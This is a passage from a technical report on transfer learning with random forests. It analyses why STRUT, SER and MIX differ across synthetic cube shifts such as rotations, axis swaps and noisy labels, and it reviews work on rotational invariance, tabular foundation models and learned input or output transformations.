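Adaptation removed little error on the sine task. STRUT's error there is 13.3%, well below its 19.2% on rotation, so the sine shift seems to be the milder of the two. But the source boundary is almost flat, and a model that cuts the cube at x₂ = 0.5 mislabels only the points between that cut and the target's wave. The average distance between a wave of height a and its midline is 2a/π. If heights are uniform between 0 and 0.5, their average is 0.25, so the flat cut has an error of about 16%. STRUT therefore removed less than 3 points, and SER and MIX removed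 even less.

On inversion, by contrast, an unadapted model gets nearly everything wrong, but all three methods reduce the error to about 6%. The error after adaptation can therefore be small even when the source-only error is large.

Adaptation may have done harm on the noisy target. A perfect source model has no error there, but the real source forest learned from only 320 examples and must have had some. For a rough estimate, suppose a learner is given the fact that the positives form a single box, and it fits the smallest box around the positives in its sample. If k points are uniform over an interval, the distance between the lowest and the highest is on average (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the interval's length. About 80 of the 320 examples are positive, so the learner's box fills on average (79/81)³, or 93%, of the true one. It misses 7% of a region that covers a quarter of the cube, which gives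 an error of about 2%.

A forest isn't restricted to predicting positives inside a single box, so its error would probably be somewhat above 2%. But it would have to be much higher to reach the 14.9% that SER, the best of the three methods, had after adaptation. Leaving the source forest alone would almost certainly have been better than adapting it to the noisy labels.

The same imaginary learner can roughly stand in for the missing target-only column. When it trains on 64 clean target examples, about 16 are positive for a standard box, and its error is about 8%. About 32 are positive after expansion, with an error of about 9%, and about 8 after shrinking, with an error of about 7%. MIX's error is about 2 points higher than the learner's on expansion and about 2 points lower on shrinking, so expansion is again the harder task by this comparison.

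Five of the tasks can be compared without knowing the target-only error. In the mixture, translation, axis-swap and noisy-source tasks, the target is a standard random box with clean labels, and inversion is the same problem with the two labels exchanged. A learner trained from scratch on 64 examples would therefore do about equally well on all five, so any large difference between them must come from the source forest.

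Across those five tasks, STRUT's error ranges from 6.1% to 18.8%, SER's from 6.0% to 12.8%, and MIX's from 5.5% to 8.9%. STRUT's 18.8%, on the noisy source, is more than twice the yardstick of 8%, which suggests strong negative transfer. SER's 12.8% on translation may also be negative transfer, but this is less certain because a forest trained only on target data could also do much worse than a learner designed to look for a box.

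The missing columns would be easy to fill in with ADAPT's *TransferForestClassifier*, which works on forests trained in scikit-learn. A rerun could add a source-only and a target-only forest to every trial and vary the target sample size, which Segev and colleagues fixed at 64 for all the cube tasks. It might not reproduce their numbers exactly, because they do not specify how they drew the shapes of the boxes, or whether the axis of rotation passes through the box's centre or a corner of the cube. Both choices affect how much the source and target regions overlap.

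### Does the winner depend on whether features keep their meaning?

Segev and colleagues concluded from these tasks that SER clearly outperforms STRUT when source and target features do not correspond, as in pixel images. They also wrote that STRUT can easily outperform SER when the features do correspond, as with inversion.

Some of the results fit this rule. Translation and expansion keep each feature's role the same, and STRUT has the lower error on both. Rotation mixes the features, and SER's error is 5.8 points lower than STRUT's. Shrinking is an exception, because it also keeps each feature's role the same, but SER's error is about half of STRUT's.

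The axis swap is the clearest counterexample to the rule. STRUT's error is 9.0%, lower than SER's 11.8%. By the rule, SER should have the lower error, because the swap applies one feature's limits to another and so completely breaks the correspondence between features.

The inversion example doesn't hold in the cube either, where the errors are 6.1% for STRUT and 6.0% for SER. It does hold for handwritten digits with inverted colours, where STRUT had a lower error than SER at all three target sample sizes. Inverting an image's colours changes its features but not its label, so a tree's thresholds end up in the wrong places. Inverting the box swaps the labels and leaves the features unchanged, and both SER and STRUT can correct this by relabelling the tree's leaves.

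The claim about pixels has better support. Turning an image upside down moves every pixel to the opposite position, so going from 6s to 9s is roughly an axis swap with 64 features instead of three. SER had an error of 2.9% on that task and STRUT 5.4%, whereas STRUT had the lower error in the cube. The number of features may explain the difference. A tree needs all three features to isolate a box in a cube, so it still tests the right ones after a swap, but a tree that recognises digits may rely on a few pixels that no longer carry the same information once the image is turned.

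## Why do translations, axis swaps and rotations differ in cost?

STRUT's error is three times as high after a rotation as after a translation, with the axis swap in between, while SER's errors on the three tasks are close together. Rotation therefore mainly harms STRUT, which can move thresholds but not add them.

A shift can increase a transferred model's error because it changes the labels of many inputs, or because the adapted model needs a complicated structure to express the new rule. The size of the disagreement region measures how many labels change, and one can calculate it by hand for boxes in a cube.

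### How many inputs change label

Suppose a box with sides s₁, s₂, s₃ and volume V moves by t₁, t₂, t₃ along the three axes. If no move is longer than the corresponding side, the old and new boxes overlap in a smaller box, and

P_T(D) = 2[V − (s₁ − |t₁|)(s₂ − |t₂|)(s₃ − |t₃|)].

A cube-shaped box that fills a quarter of the input cube has sides of 0.63. Moving it by 0.1 along one axis changes the labels of about 8% of inputs, and moving it by 0.1 along all three axes changes about 20%.

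Segev and colleagues chose the displacement at random. If the old and new positions are independent and uniform over all positions where this box fits, the box moves by 0.12 along each axis on average, and the average disagreement is 24%. An unadapted model would then be barely better than a constant guess, which has an error of 25%.

An axis swap can change many labels or none. The box [0, 0.5] × [0, 1] × [0, 0.5] is longest along the second axis. Swapping axes 1 and 2 makes it longest along the first, so half of it overlaps the original and 25% of inputs change label. Swapping axes 1 and 3 leaves the box unchanged, so no labels change.

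For a cube-shaped box, a swap is a translation. If the box starts at 0.1 on the first axis and 0.3 on the second, it ends up at 0.3 and 0.1, so it has moved 0.2 up the first axis and 0.2 down the second. With random positions, the average disagreement is 17% for a swap and 24% for a random translation. For a randomly placed box with sides of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the averages are 25% and 28%.

In both examples, the swap changes fewer labels than the translation. SER also has a lower error on the swap than on the translation, but STRUT has a higher one. Since swapping the axes of a cube-shaped box only translates it, STRUT's extra error on the swap task probably comes from boxes with unequal sides.

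The long box shows how this could happen. It spans the whole second axis, so a minimal source tree tests only features 1 and 3. After axes 1 and 2 are swapped, the label depends on features 2 and 3. STRUT cannot add a test on feature 2, so even its best thresholds leave an error of 25%, the same as before adaptation. SER can grow the missing split. This problem is smaller in real forests, because the random choice of features at each node puts some tests on feature 2 into the trees.

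The number of labels a rotation changes depends on its axis. Suppose a square pillar with a 0.5 by 0.5 base stands in the middle of the cube and reaches from floor to ceiling. Turning it by 45 degrees about the vertical axis through its center changes the labels of only 8.6% of inputs, because the old and new bases share a large octagon. That is about as many as the 0.1 translation along one axis changes. Turning the pillar by 45 degrees about a vertical edge of the cube changes the labels of 36% of inputs and moves half of the pillar out of the cube.

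The centre of rotation therefore matters a great deal, but Segev and colleagues don't state it. They mention a standard rotation matrix, which turns points about the origin, a corner of the cube. But if all orientations were equally likely, only an eighth of the box on average would land where all three coordinates are positive. Positives would then fill at most about 3% of the cube, so always guessing negative would give an error of at most about 3%, compared with 13% to 19% for the forests. They more likely turned each box about its own centre or the centre of the cube, or else turned the inputs along with it.

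If the boxes turned about their own centres, STRUT may have done worse than no adaptation. Turning a cube-shaped box 45 degrees about an axis parallel to a side changes the labels of 8.6% of inputs, and turning it 60 degrees about the long diagonal changes 12.5%. Both are well below STRUT's 19.2% error. Turning a flatter box can change more labels. For example, a slab 0.25 thick through the middle of the cube changes the labels of 38% of inputs when turned on its edge. Without knowing the shapes of the boxes, we cannot tell how often STRUT did worse than no adaptation.

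### The staircase

A box that has moved or swapped axes still has sides parallel to the axes, so a tree needs at most six thresholds to isolate it. Most rotations tilt the sides, and six thresholds are then no longer enough. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) describes the general problem that a tree whose splits each test one feature must approximate a slanted boundary with a series of cuts at right angles, which makes the tree deeper and breaks up its regions.

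The pillar shows how many cuts this takes. Seen from above, one slanted edge of the turned base rises by h over a horizontal distance w. Suppose a tree follows it with k flat steps of equal width. The best height for each step is halfway up the stretch of edge that it covers. This leaves two small right triangles of mislabelled inputs, one above the step and one below it, each w/(2k) wide and h/(2k) high. Together they have an area of wh/(4k²), so the k steps along the edge have a total error of

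k × wh/(4k²) = wh/(4k).

For the pillar, w and h are both 0.354, and the errors along the four edges add up to 0.125/k. If the outermost steps stop a little short of the corners, the total error falls slightly, to 0.125/(k + ½). A tree that divides the base into vertical strips needs 6k − 2 thresholds to build this staircase.

| Steps per edge | Thresholds | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.3% |
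| 2 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 28 | 2.3% |
| 12 | 70 | 1.0% |

With one step per edge, the staircase is a single upright box with an error of 8.3%, compared with 8.6% for the unadapted source rule. So if a source tree has only the four thresholds that the upright pillar requires, refitting them perfectly reduces the error by 0.3 percentage points. After a translation, refitting the same four thresholds would remove all the error.

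The number of steps grows faster when the axis of rotation is slanted. The height of a face then varies in two directions, so getting the error down to a multiple of 1/k takes about k² steps. Halving the error takes about four times as many steps instead of twice as many.

The shape of the disagreement region also makes a rotation hard to learn from a small sample, because the changed labels are split among small regions and the sample contains little evidence about each one. Moving the cube-shaped box by 0.1 along one axis creates two slabs of changed labels, each covering 4% of the inputs. With 64 target examples, a given slab has a 7% chance of containing none of them. Turning the pillar changes about the same number of labels in total, but they lie in eight slivers, each covering 1.1% of the inputs, and a given sliver has a 50% chance of containing no target examples.

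This plausibly explains why rotation hurts STRUT much more than SER. STRUT has to build the staircase from the thresholds already in the source tree, while SER can grow new steps wherever it has target examples. The explanation is an inference from how the two algorithms work, since Segev and colleagues did not count the steps in the adapted trees. Their source trees probably had some spare thresholds that STRUT could reuse, so it would have been less limited than in the pillar example. A rotation can also change the label proportions at many nodes, which can mislead STRUT's divergence gain.

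A rerun could test the explanation by recording the error at each angle. For a pillar turning about its own axis, STRUT's disadvantage should be largest near 45 degrees and vanish at 90, where the sides are again parallel to the axes. The published figure averages over random angles and axes, so it would not show such a pattern.

Other trees avoid the staircase by splitting on weighted sums of features, so one test can follow a slanted face. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* transforms the features first, then trains an ordinary forest on the result. An algorithm could also search for the rotation and reverse it.

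### Learners that ignore the direction of the axes

Some learning methods have no preferred axes. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating every training and test input in the same way never changes its predictions. In symbols, let L[S](x) be the prediction for x after training on the sample S. The condition is that

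L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)

for every sample S, input x and rotation M, where MS is the sample with all its inputs rotated. If training involves chance, the two predictions must have the same distribution.

A standard neural network meets this condition when its initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in all directions. The first layer takes weighted sums of the features, and rotating the weights together with the inputs leaves those sums unchanged. Support vector machines with the usual kernels are also invariant to rotation, but decision trees that split on single features are not.

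For an invariant learner, a rotated problem is exactly as hard to learn from scratch as the original, but a model it has already trained can still make errors when the target is rotated. If the source model is perfect and only the target is rotated, the source-only error is P_T(D), whatever method produced the model. Ng's condition rotates the training and test data together, so it describes the target-only error, not the transferred error. In the cube benchmark, the condition does not hold exactly even for the target-only error if only the labelled box turns, because the inputs still fill an upright cube.

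Rotational invariance can also increase the number of examples a learner needs. Ng proves that for any rotationally invariant learner there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold, but the learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε, where n is the number of features and ε the permitted error. A good feature-selection method needs a number proportional only to log n. Because a rotation can turn a rule that uses one feature into a rule that uses a mixture of all the features, the invariant learner cannot treat the first rule as simpler than the second.

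Ng's experiments compared two versions of logistic regression. One penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged, and the other penalises the sum of their absolute values, which depends on the axes. With 100 examples and only one relevant feature, the error of the squared-weight version rose towards 50% as the total number of features grew to 1,000, while the error of the absolute-value version stayed very low.

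*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives a more general bound. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around the origin, a rotation-invariant learner has the same expected loss on every rotated copy of a problem. That loss therefore cannot be lower than the best possible learner's expected loss on a randomly rotated copy. The invariant learner cannot use any information that the original axes carry about the answer.

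This effect is small in a cube with three features. But ordinary tables often have dozens of columns, many of them irrelevant, and there it can determine which method is most accurate. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets and found that the trees did better. When the researchers randomly rotated the numerical classification datasets, the accuracy of a ResNet, a plain network with skip connections, did not change, but all the other models lost accuracy and the neural networks ranked above the trees.

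When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the features before rotating the data, accuracy fell less in the models that rotation harmed. This fits Ng's argument, because a rotation spreads irrelevant features over all the new ones, so a tree can no longer ignore them. *Back To The Roots* (2023) describes an extreme case in a search for unusual events in particle physics. With rotated features and three added columns of noise, boosted trees did no better than chance, while neural networks still beat chance.

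These experiments rotate the training and test data in the same way, so there is no shift between source and target. They show how much a learner relies on the original axes, and therefore how much harder a rotated target would be for it to learn from scratch, but not how well a model trained on the original features adapts to rotated ones.

### Tabular foundation models

Many newer models for tables fit neither group neatly. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a very large number of tables, often synthetic, and then uses the labelled rows of a new table to predict the missing labels without further training. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced an early model of this kind, reports that random rotations removed most of the predictive accuracy of LightGBM, a tree method, but had no effect on a standard neural network and made TabPFN only slightly worse. TabPFN also lost accuracy when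 irrelevant features were added, which the paper links to the model being nearly invariant to rotation.

Later models differ in how well they keep features separate. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added seven irrelevant columns for every real one to 42 regression datasets. The median drop in R², the share of variance a model explains, was 0.071 for TabDPT, which represents each row as a single unit, and 0.001 for TabPFN v2, which keeps a separate representation for every cell.

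The released models also differ in their pretraining data, so Zhao and colleagues trained small versions of both designs on the same linear problems. The design with separate cells came much closer to the best possible predictions when only one of 10 or 20 features mattered, but the gap almost disappeared when all the features mattered.

The mathematics of the two cases explains this. When every feature matters, the best prediction for a new row x is proportional to

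Σᵢ ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ yᵢ,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the labelled rows and their outputs. A rotation leaves the inner products ⟨x, xᵢ⟩ unchanged, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the direction of the axes. When few features matter, the best prediction weights each feature by the probability that it is relevant, which is impossible without knowing where one feature ends and the next begins.

A rotation can even help when the original axes carry little useful information. *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies tabular foundation models to images and texts, each represented by hundreds of numbers from a pretrained network. The usual approach compresses these numbers with principal component analysis, which produces columns ordered from most to least variable. The tabular model then rescales every column to the same variance, which gives weak, mostly noisy columns the same weight as strong ones. If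 the compression keeps n − 1 columns for n labelled examples, the rescaled examples are all exactly the same distance apart, whatever their labels.

Qiao and colleagues randomly rotate the compressed columns before rescaling them. Each new column mixes strong and weak ones, so the variances are already nearly equal and the rescaling preserves most of the structure. Over 24 image tasks with 50 labelled examples per class, the rotation raised the average score from 75.2 to 77.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With all the labelled data, the average was 84.3 with or without rotation. Qiao and colleagues did not rotate ordinary table columns in tasks that also had them.

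Axis swaps also raise the question of whether column order matters to these models. It does not affect a forest, apart from chance effects in training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that reordering a table's columns could change the accuracy of some models by up to 8 points, and traces the effect to components that mark a column's position. In TabPFN v2, setting one matrix of positional weights to zero made the predictions independent of the order of its column groups without changing its accuracy.

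Some models are not very sensitive to column order. Mitra, another model in that study, has no positional markers, and its predictions barely change when the columns move. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) presents a model that is not guaranteed by design to be insensitive to column order, but its average classification accuracy on one benchmark varied by only about 0.2 points across five column orders.

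All these tests reorder the columns in the same way for labelled and unlabelled rows. If two columns are swapped only in the rows to be predicted, even Mitra compares the wrong columns. Insensitivity to column order therefore does not protect a model against an axis swap between source and target.

### Rotating an image is not rotating its features

The word "rotation" means something different for images. In an 8-by-8 image, each pixel is a feature, so the feature space has 64 dimensions. Turning the image by 180 degrees, as in the transfer between 6s and 9s, swaps 32 pairs of axes. This creates no slanted faces, so no staircase is needed.

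| Change to the image | Effect on the pixel features |
|---|---|
| Brightening every pixel equally | A translation, apart from pixels already at full brightness |
| Inverting the colours | A mirror reflection along every axis |
| Turning by 90 or 180 degrees | A reordering of the features |
| Turning by 10 degrees | Each new pixel blends a few old neighbours |
| Moving the picture one pixel to the right | A reordering, with some pixels lost at the edge |

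A random rotation of the 64-dimensional space turns every feature into a mixture of all 64 pixels, and the result looks like noise to a person. A learner invariant to such rotations would learn equally well from the rotated images and the originals.

If every 9 were exactly a 6 turned upside down, a source tree could adapt perfectly by testing the opposite pixel at each node and keeping its thresholds. STRUT instead keeps the pixels and changes the thresholds. Its higher error on the 6s and 9s is therefore evidence about reordered features, and we can infer little from it about the slanted boundaries in the cube's rotation task.

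For images, "invariance" also has a second meaning. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) call a trained model invariant to a transformation if transforming an image doesn't change the model's output. Ng's definition concerns the training procedure as a whole, so a standard network trained only on upright digits can satisfy it and still misclassify an upside-down one.

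Speicher and colleagues built images by pasting photographs of objects onto natural backgrounds and applying transformations such as translations, rotations and blurring. They trained networks on one set of objects, then retrained only the output layer on other objects. Whether the first task included the transformations used in the second mattered as much as, and often more than, the number of training images, the network's architecture or the choice of objects.

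## Can the transformation be learned and undone?

STRUT and SER adapt to a rotation by editing the trees, which then have to approximate every slanted face with axis-aligned cuts. If the target is just a rotated and shifted copy of the source, an algorithm can instead leave the forest unchanged and transform each input before passing it in. With the right transformation, the six thresholds that isolate an upright box also isolate the tilted one.

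Pan, Vermetten and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning of Surrogate Models via Domain Affine Transformation*, took this approach with random forests that predict numbers. Their forests are surrogate models, cheap stand-ins for a simulation or experiment that is expensive to run. They assume that

f_T(x) = f_S(Wx + v),

where W is a rotation and v a translation. The adapted model is the source model applied to Wx + v, and the algorithm fits only W and v to the target sample, by minimising the mean squared error.

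In Pan and colleagues' synthetic tests, the inputs are uniform over the same cube in both domains and only the function changes. In this report's terms, that is a concept shift, although they describe the shift as a change in the input distribution that leaves P(y|x) unchanged.

### Searching over rotations

In d dimensions, a translation has d free parameters and a rotation has d(d − 1)/2, one for each pair of axes. Together they have d(d + 1)/2, which is 6 in three dimensions, 15 in five and 55 in ten. These counts are far smaller than the thousands of thresholds in a typical forest.

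The entries of W are hard to search directly, because changing one of them usually turns W into something other than a rotation. Pan and colleagues search over antisymmetric matrices instead. An antisymmetric matrix A has zeros on its diagonal, and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above, so exactly d(d − 1)/2 entries are free. The matrix exponential then converts A to W:

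W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The matrix W = exp(A) is always a rotation. Since Aᵀ = −A, WᵀW equals exp(−A)exp(A), which is the identity, so W preserves lengths and angles. Its determinant is e raised to the sum of A's diagonal entries, which is e⁰ = 1, so W contains no reflection. In two dimensions, A has one free number θ, and W rotates the plane by θ.

Pan and colleagues use CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which uses only the loss of each candidate. Gradient descent doesn't work here because a forest's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CMA-ES draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, adjusts its width and shape, and repeats. Pan and colleagues restart the search several times to reduce the risk of stopping at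 a poor solution.

### Twenty-four test functions

The main test uses the 24 functions of the Black-Box Optimization Benchmark, a standard collection for comparing optimisers. For each function, Pan and colleagues trained a source forest on 1,000 points per dimension and created targets by applying random rotations and translations. They measured the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average size of the true and predicted values and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The figures below are averages over ten runs with 50 target points.

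| Function | Dimensions | Source-only | Target-only | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2 | 0.296 | 0.122 | 0.021 |
| F1 | 5 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| F1 | 10 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| F7 | 2 | 0.356 | 0.183 | 0.063 |
| F21 | 5 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| F23 | 5 | 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| F24 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.138 | 0.157 |
| F24 | 10 | 0.276 | 0.220 | 0.273 |

The result for F1 in two dimensions is impressive, but it tells us nothing about recovering a rotation. Apart from a constant, F1 is the squared distance from some point c, and

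‖Wx + v − c‖² = ‖x − Wᵀ(c − v)‖²,

so turning the function only moves its centre. Every shift of F1 is a translation. F7 is a better test because its contours are stepped ellipses, which do change when they turn. Transfer still cuts its error to about a third of the target-only error.

Transfer beat training from scratch on 23 of the 24 functions in two dimensions, 22 in five and 19 in ten. It seems to help less as the dimension rises, although Pan and colleagues conclude from the same results that the method works especially well in high dimensions. In their tables, the transferred error for F1 is 17% of the target-only error in two dimensions, 47% in five and 75% in ten, and F2, F3 and F7 show the same trend. This trend is not surprising, because in ten dimensions the 50 target points have to determine 55 parameters, and the source forest's training points are spread much more thinly.

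The method did worst on F16 and F21 to F24, which have many separate peaks and valleys. On F23 in five dimensions, the unadapted source forest significantly outperformed the transferred one. Pan and colleagues attribute these failures to the source forest underfitting the source function, since transforming the forest's inputs cannot make it more accurate than it was on the source.

That explanation fits F23, where all three errors are within 0.01 of each other and even new target data barely help. It is less convincing for F24. In ten dimensions, a forest trained from scratch on 50 target points has an error of 0.220, while the source forest, trained on 10,000 points, still has an error of 0.273 after adaptation. If F24 were too hard for a forest, the forest trained on 50 points should do no better. Perhaps the search did not find the right W and v, or too many transformed inputs landed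 where the source forest had no training data.

### What a rotation and a translation cannot undo

Inputs can fall outside the source's range even when W and v are exactly right, because rotating a cube about its centre pushes its corners out of the original cube. For a uniformly random rotation, about 12% of inputs fall outside in two dimensions, roughly a third in five and more than half in ten. A translation pushes more inputs out. The source model has to extrapolate for all of them.

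Some of the benchmark shifts described earlier are also outside the assumed family. Swapping two axes is a reflection, with determinant −1, which no antisymmetric matrix can produce. The easiest remedy is to run the search again with one feature's sign reversed and keep the solution with the lower loss. This adds no parameters.

The swap causes no difficulty for a box, though. A box is its own mirror image, so swapping two of its axes gives the same region as a quarter turn followed by a translation. An even number of swaps also makes a rotation, so the transfer from 6s to 9s, which takes 32 swaps, is within the family. But with 64 pixels, W and v would have 2,080 parameters.

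Changes of scale are a more serious limitation. Rotations and translations preserve volume, so a source box that fills 25% of the cube still fills at most 25% after any such map. If the target box fills 50%, the adapted model must mislabel at least 25% of inputs, which is no better than a perfect source model does without adaptation. Allowing any matrix in place of W would fix this but raise the number of parameters from 15 to 30 in five dimensions and from 55 to 110 in ten.

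### Four practical tasks

Nobody designed a rotation into the practical tasks that Pan and colleagues tried, so the assumption itself is on trial.

| Task | What the model predicts | Source and target | When training from scratch catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interplanetary flights | Energy needed for given departure and arrival times | Different launch windows | About 100 target points |
| Robot arm | Torque at one joint | Different joints | Depends on the pair of joints |
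| Car braking | Braking distance for two brake-control settings | Different tyres and loads | About 30 target points, or sooner |
| Video-game levels | Quality scores of generated levels | Different versions of a scoring task | Close to 1,000 target points in most cases |

On the flights, the transferred forest was usually the best of the three models when there were fewer than 100 points. With only 10 points, it sometimes did worse than the unadapted source model, which Pan and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

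The robot arm gave the most uneven results. At every sample size, transfer from joint 1 to joint 3 worked well, but transfer from joint 7 to joint 1 was worse than training from scratch. The model's 21 inputs are the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints, so W and v together have 231 parameters. There is also no obvious physical reason why a rotation that mixes positions with accelerations should turn one joint's torque into another's.

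The braking data cover only 10,101 combinations of settings, so Pan and colleagues could fit W and v to the entire target. Even then, the error of transfers involving the third vehicle set-up hardly fell, which a shortage of target data cannot explain. Unless the optimiser failed with only three parameters to find, no rotation and translation of the settings turns one vehicle's braking distances into the other's.

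### Adding a nonlinear warp

Pan, Vermetten and colleagues (2025) tried a more flexible map in a follow-up, *Transfer Learning of Surrogate Models*. It stretches and compresses each input before rotating and translating it:

f_T(x) = f_S(Wφ(x) + v).

Each component of φ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive parameters. If both are 1, the curve is a straight line and there is no warping. Other values squeeze one or both ends of the range. The warping adds two parameters per dimension, bringing the total to 7 in two dimensions, 25 in five and 75 in ten.

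The follow-up uses Gaussian processes, smooth regression models whose gradients can guide the search. In two dimensions, with an exponential-shaped warp and 20 target points, the transferred model had a lower error on 22 of the 24 functions than a model trained from scratch. With 80 target points, it had a lower error on only eight.

The transferred model's error stopped falling as target points were added. On F1 it was 0.059 with 20 points and 0.061 with 80, while the error of a model trained only on target data fell from 0.108 to 0.039. The researchers generated these targets by warping, rotating and translating the source, so a perfect map exists for each. The remaining error must come from failing to find that map, from inputs outside the source's range, or from the source model itself.

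In ten dimensions, with 40 target points on F1, the transferred model had an error of 0.034 and the target-only model 1.61. Most of this gap is due to the target-only model's failure, since even the unadapted source model had an error of only 0.112. With 400 points, the target-only model had a lower error than the transferred model, 0.014 compared with 0.031.

Pan and colleagues also ran versions with only the warp or only the rotation and translation. Fitting the warp alone gave lower errors on most functions than fitting everything together, which they take as evidence that extra parameters make the search harder. However, the warp-only targets were also simpler, so the lower errors may not be due only to having fewer parameters. In another test, they used only target points from inside the source's range. This helped considerably on some two-dimensional functions, including F6, F23 and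 F24, but made little difference in five dimensions.

On the braking data, the full map with the warp consistently beat rotation and translation alone, including in transfers that involved the third vehicle set-up. Training from scratch was still best for those transfers, however, so the warp was too simple for them.

*Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses a more general form of transfer, with one map on the inputs and another on the outputs. Both maps are based on optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while minimizing a chosen measure of total movement. The error bound shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of input dimensions and the smoothness of the target distribution, but not on the smoothness of the function being learned, so a simple function does not by itself make such maps easy to estimate.

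### Undoing a rotation without labels

When each input has its own rotation, no single W can correct them all. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Park and Park, 2026) addresses this problem for networks that recognise three-dimensional objects from point clouds. The method sends rotated copies of an object to the network and keeps the rotation that gives the most confident prediction. It again uses CMA-ES, with three parameters per object, and needs neither target labels nor access to the network's weights.

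They measure success against an oracle that uses the labels to choose the best rotation. With one network, PointNet++, the search for labelling the parts of an object closed 76% of the gap between the unadapted model and the oracle when objects had turned only about their vertical axis, and 51% when they had been rotated arbitrarily. For classifying whole objects after arbitrary rotations, it closed 29% of the gap, raising accuracy from 12.5% to 34.0%, compared with 86.1% for the oracle.

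Park and Park attribute the weaker result to the confidence score, which tracks accuracy less closely when the network makes one prediction per object instead of one per point. The search also has to explore widely because confidence has many local peaks. With the same number of queries, gradient ascent reached 14.9% accuracy on whole objects, compared with 35.4% for CMA-ES.

The search can also rotate an object that was already upright. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) reports that transforming an already aligned input can reduce accuracy. Its method therefore transforms an input only when it looks sufficiently unlike the training data, which preserves most of the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

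### Changing the outputs instead

A map on the inputs cannot produce an output that the source model never gives. Suppose f_S(x) = sin(4πx) and f_T(x) = sin(4πx) + 4πx. The source never exceeds 1, but the target rises above 12 as x goes from 0 to 1, so no map on the inputs can turn the source into the target. Adding the linear term 4πx to the source's output gives the target exactly.

This example comes from Du, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions*, who study transfer of the form

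f_T(x) = G(f_S(x), w(x)).

The user chooses the transformation function G, and the algorithm learns the auxiliary function w from target data. With G(a, b) = a + b, w is an offset, as in Li and Paul's method of fitting a second forest to the residuals. With G(a, b) = ab, w is a scale factor. With G(a, b) = b, the method reduces to training from scratch on target data alone.

The advantage depends on whether w is smoother than f_T. For kernel smoothing, which predicts a weighted average of nearby outputs, Du and colleagues prove that the expected squared error above the unavoidable noise is at most of the order of

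n_S^(−2α_S/(2α_S + d)) + n_T^(−2α_w/(2α_w + d)).

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples, and α_S and α_w measure the smoothness of f_S and w on a scale from 0 to 1. Training from scratch gives a single term like the second one, but with the smoothness of f_T in place of α_w. In three dimensions, if f_T has smoothness 0.5 and α_w is close to 1, halving the target term takes about 6 times as many target examples with transfer, compared with 16 times as many when training from scratch.

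The proof requires the target's support to lie inside the source's and G to be invertible and free of abrupt changes. The faster rate also disappears for the shifts that a map on the inputs handles well. If f_T is a translated copy of a jagged f_S, their difference is generally just as jagged, so learning that difference is no easier than learning f_T from scratch.

A user who does not know which G is right can try several and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out target examples. The number of held-out examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If "no transfer" is one of the candidates, the excess error is of the same order as that of training from scratch, which rules out severe negative transfer. Pan and colleagues' method has no such safeguard, though the same check would work for it.

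Du and colleagues predicted a new person's reaction times from brain scans, using 80 labelled trials. An offset model using kernel ridge regression explained 10.8% of the variance on average, barely more than the 10.4% explained by kernel ridge regression trained on the new person alone. The larger benefit was consistency, with the standard deviation across runs falling from 23.6 to 6.8 percentage points.

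### One model for every transformation

If the possible transformations are known in advance, a learner can prepare for all of them and use no target data. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, look for a single model h that minimises the worst-case error

max over T of P[h(T(x)) ≠ y],

where T ranges over a given class of maps and (x, y) is a source example. Each map moves an input but leaves its label unchanged. The learner applies every map to the source sample and picks the model with the lowest worst-case error on the results.

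They prove that this model's worst-case error is within ε of the best achievable by any model in its class, given a number of source examples proportional to V/ε², plus a term for the required confidence. V is the VC dimension of the class formed by combining every model with every map, which is the largest number of points that this class can label in every possible way.

V can be much larger for the combined class than for the models alone. But it does not grow if the transformations are linear, such as rotations, and every model starts with an unrestricted linear map of its inputs, as standard neural networks do. Two linear maps in a row make another linear map, so the combined class contains no new models. Trees that split on single features don't start with such a map, so rotating their inputs gives them slanted splits that they could not make before.

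The guarantee concerns the best achievable worst-case error, which may be high. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three maps in which one model has errors of 1%, 1% and 49%, and another has 49% on all three. The two models are equal by the worst-case criterion, so Montasser and colleagues also analyse a rule that aims for low error on as many maps as possible.

The sensor example from the start shows why a single model can be a poor substitute for adaptation. Readings from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7 have opposite labels before and after the drift. Any fixed model gets each of these readings wrong in one of the two cases, so its two error rates add up to at least 20% and its worst-case error is at least 10%. A transferred model can reach zero error if it has enough target labels to locate the new thresholds.

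## Why does it matter whether noise is in the source or the target?

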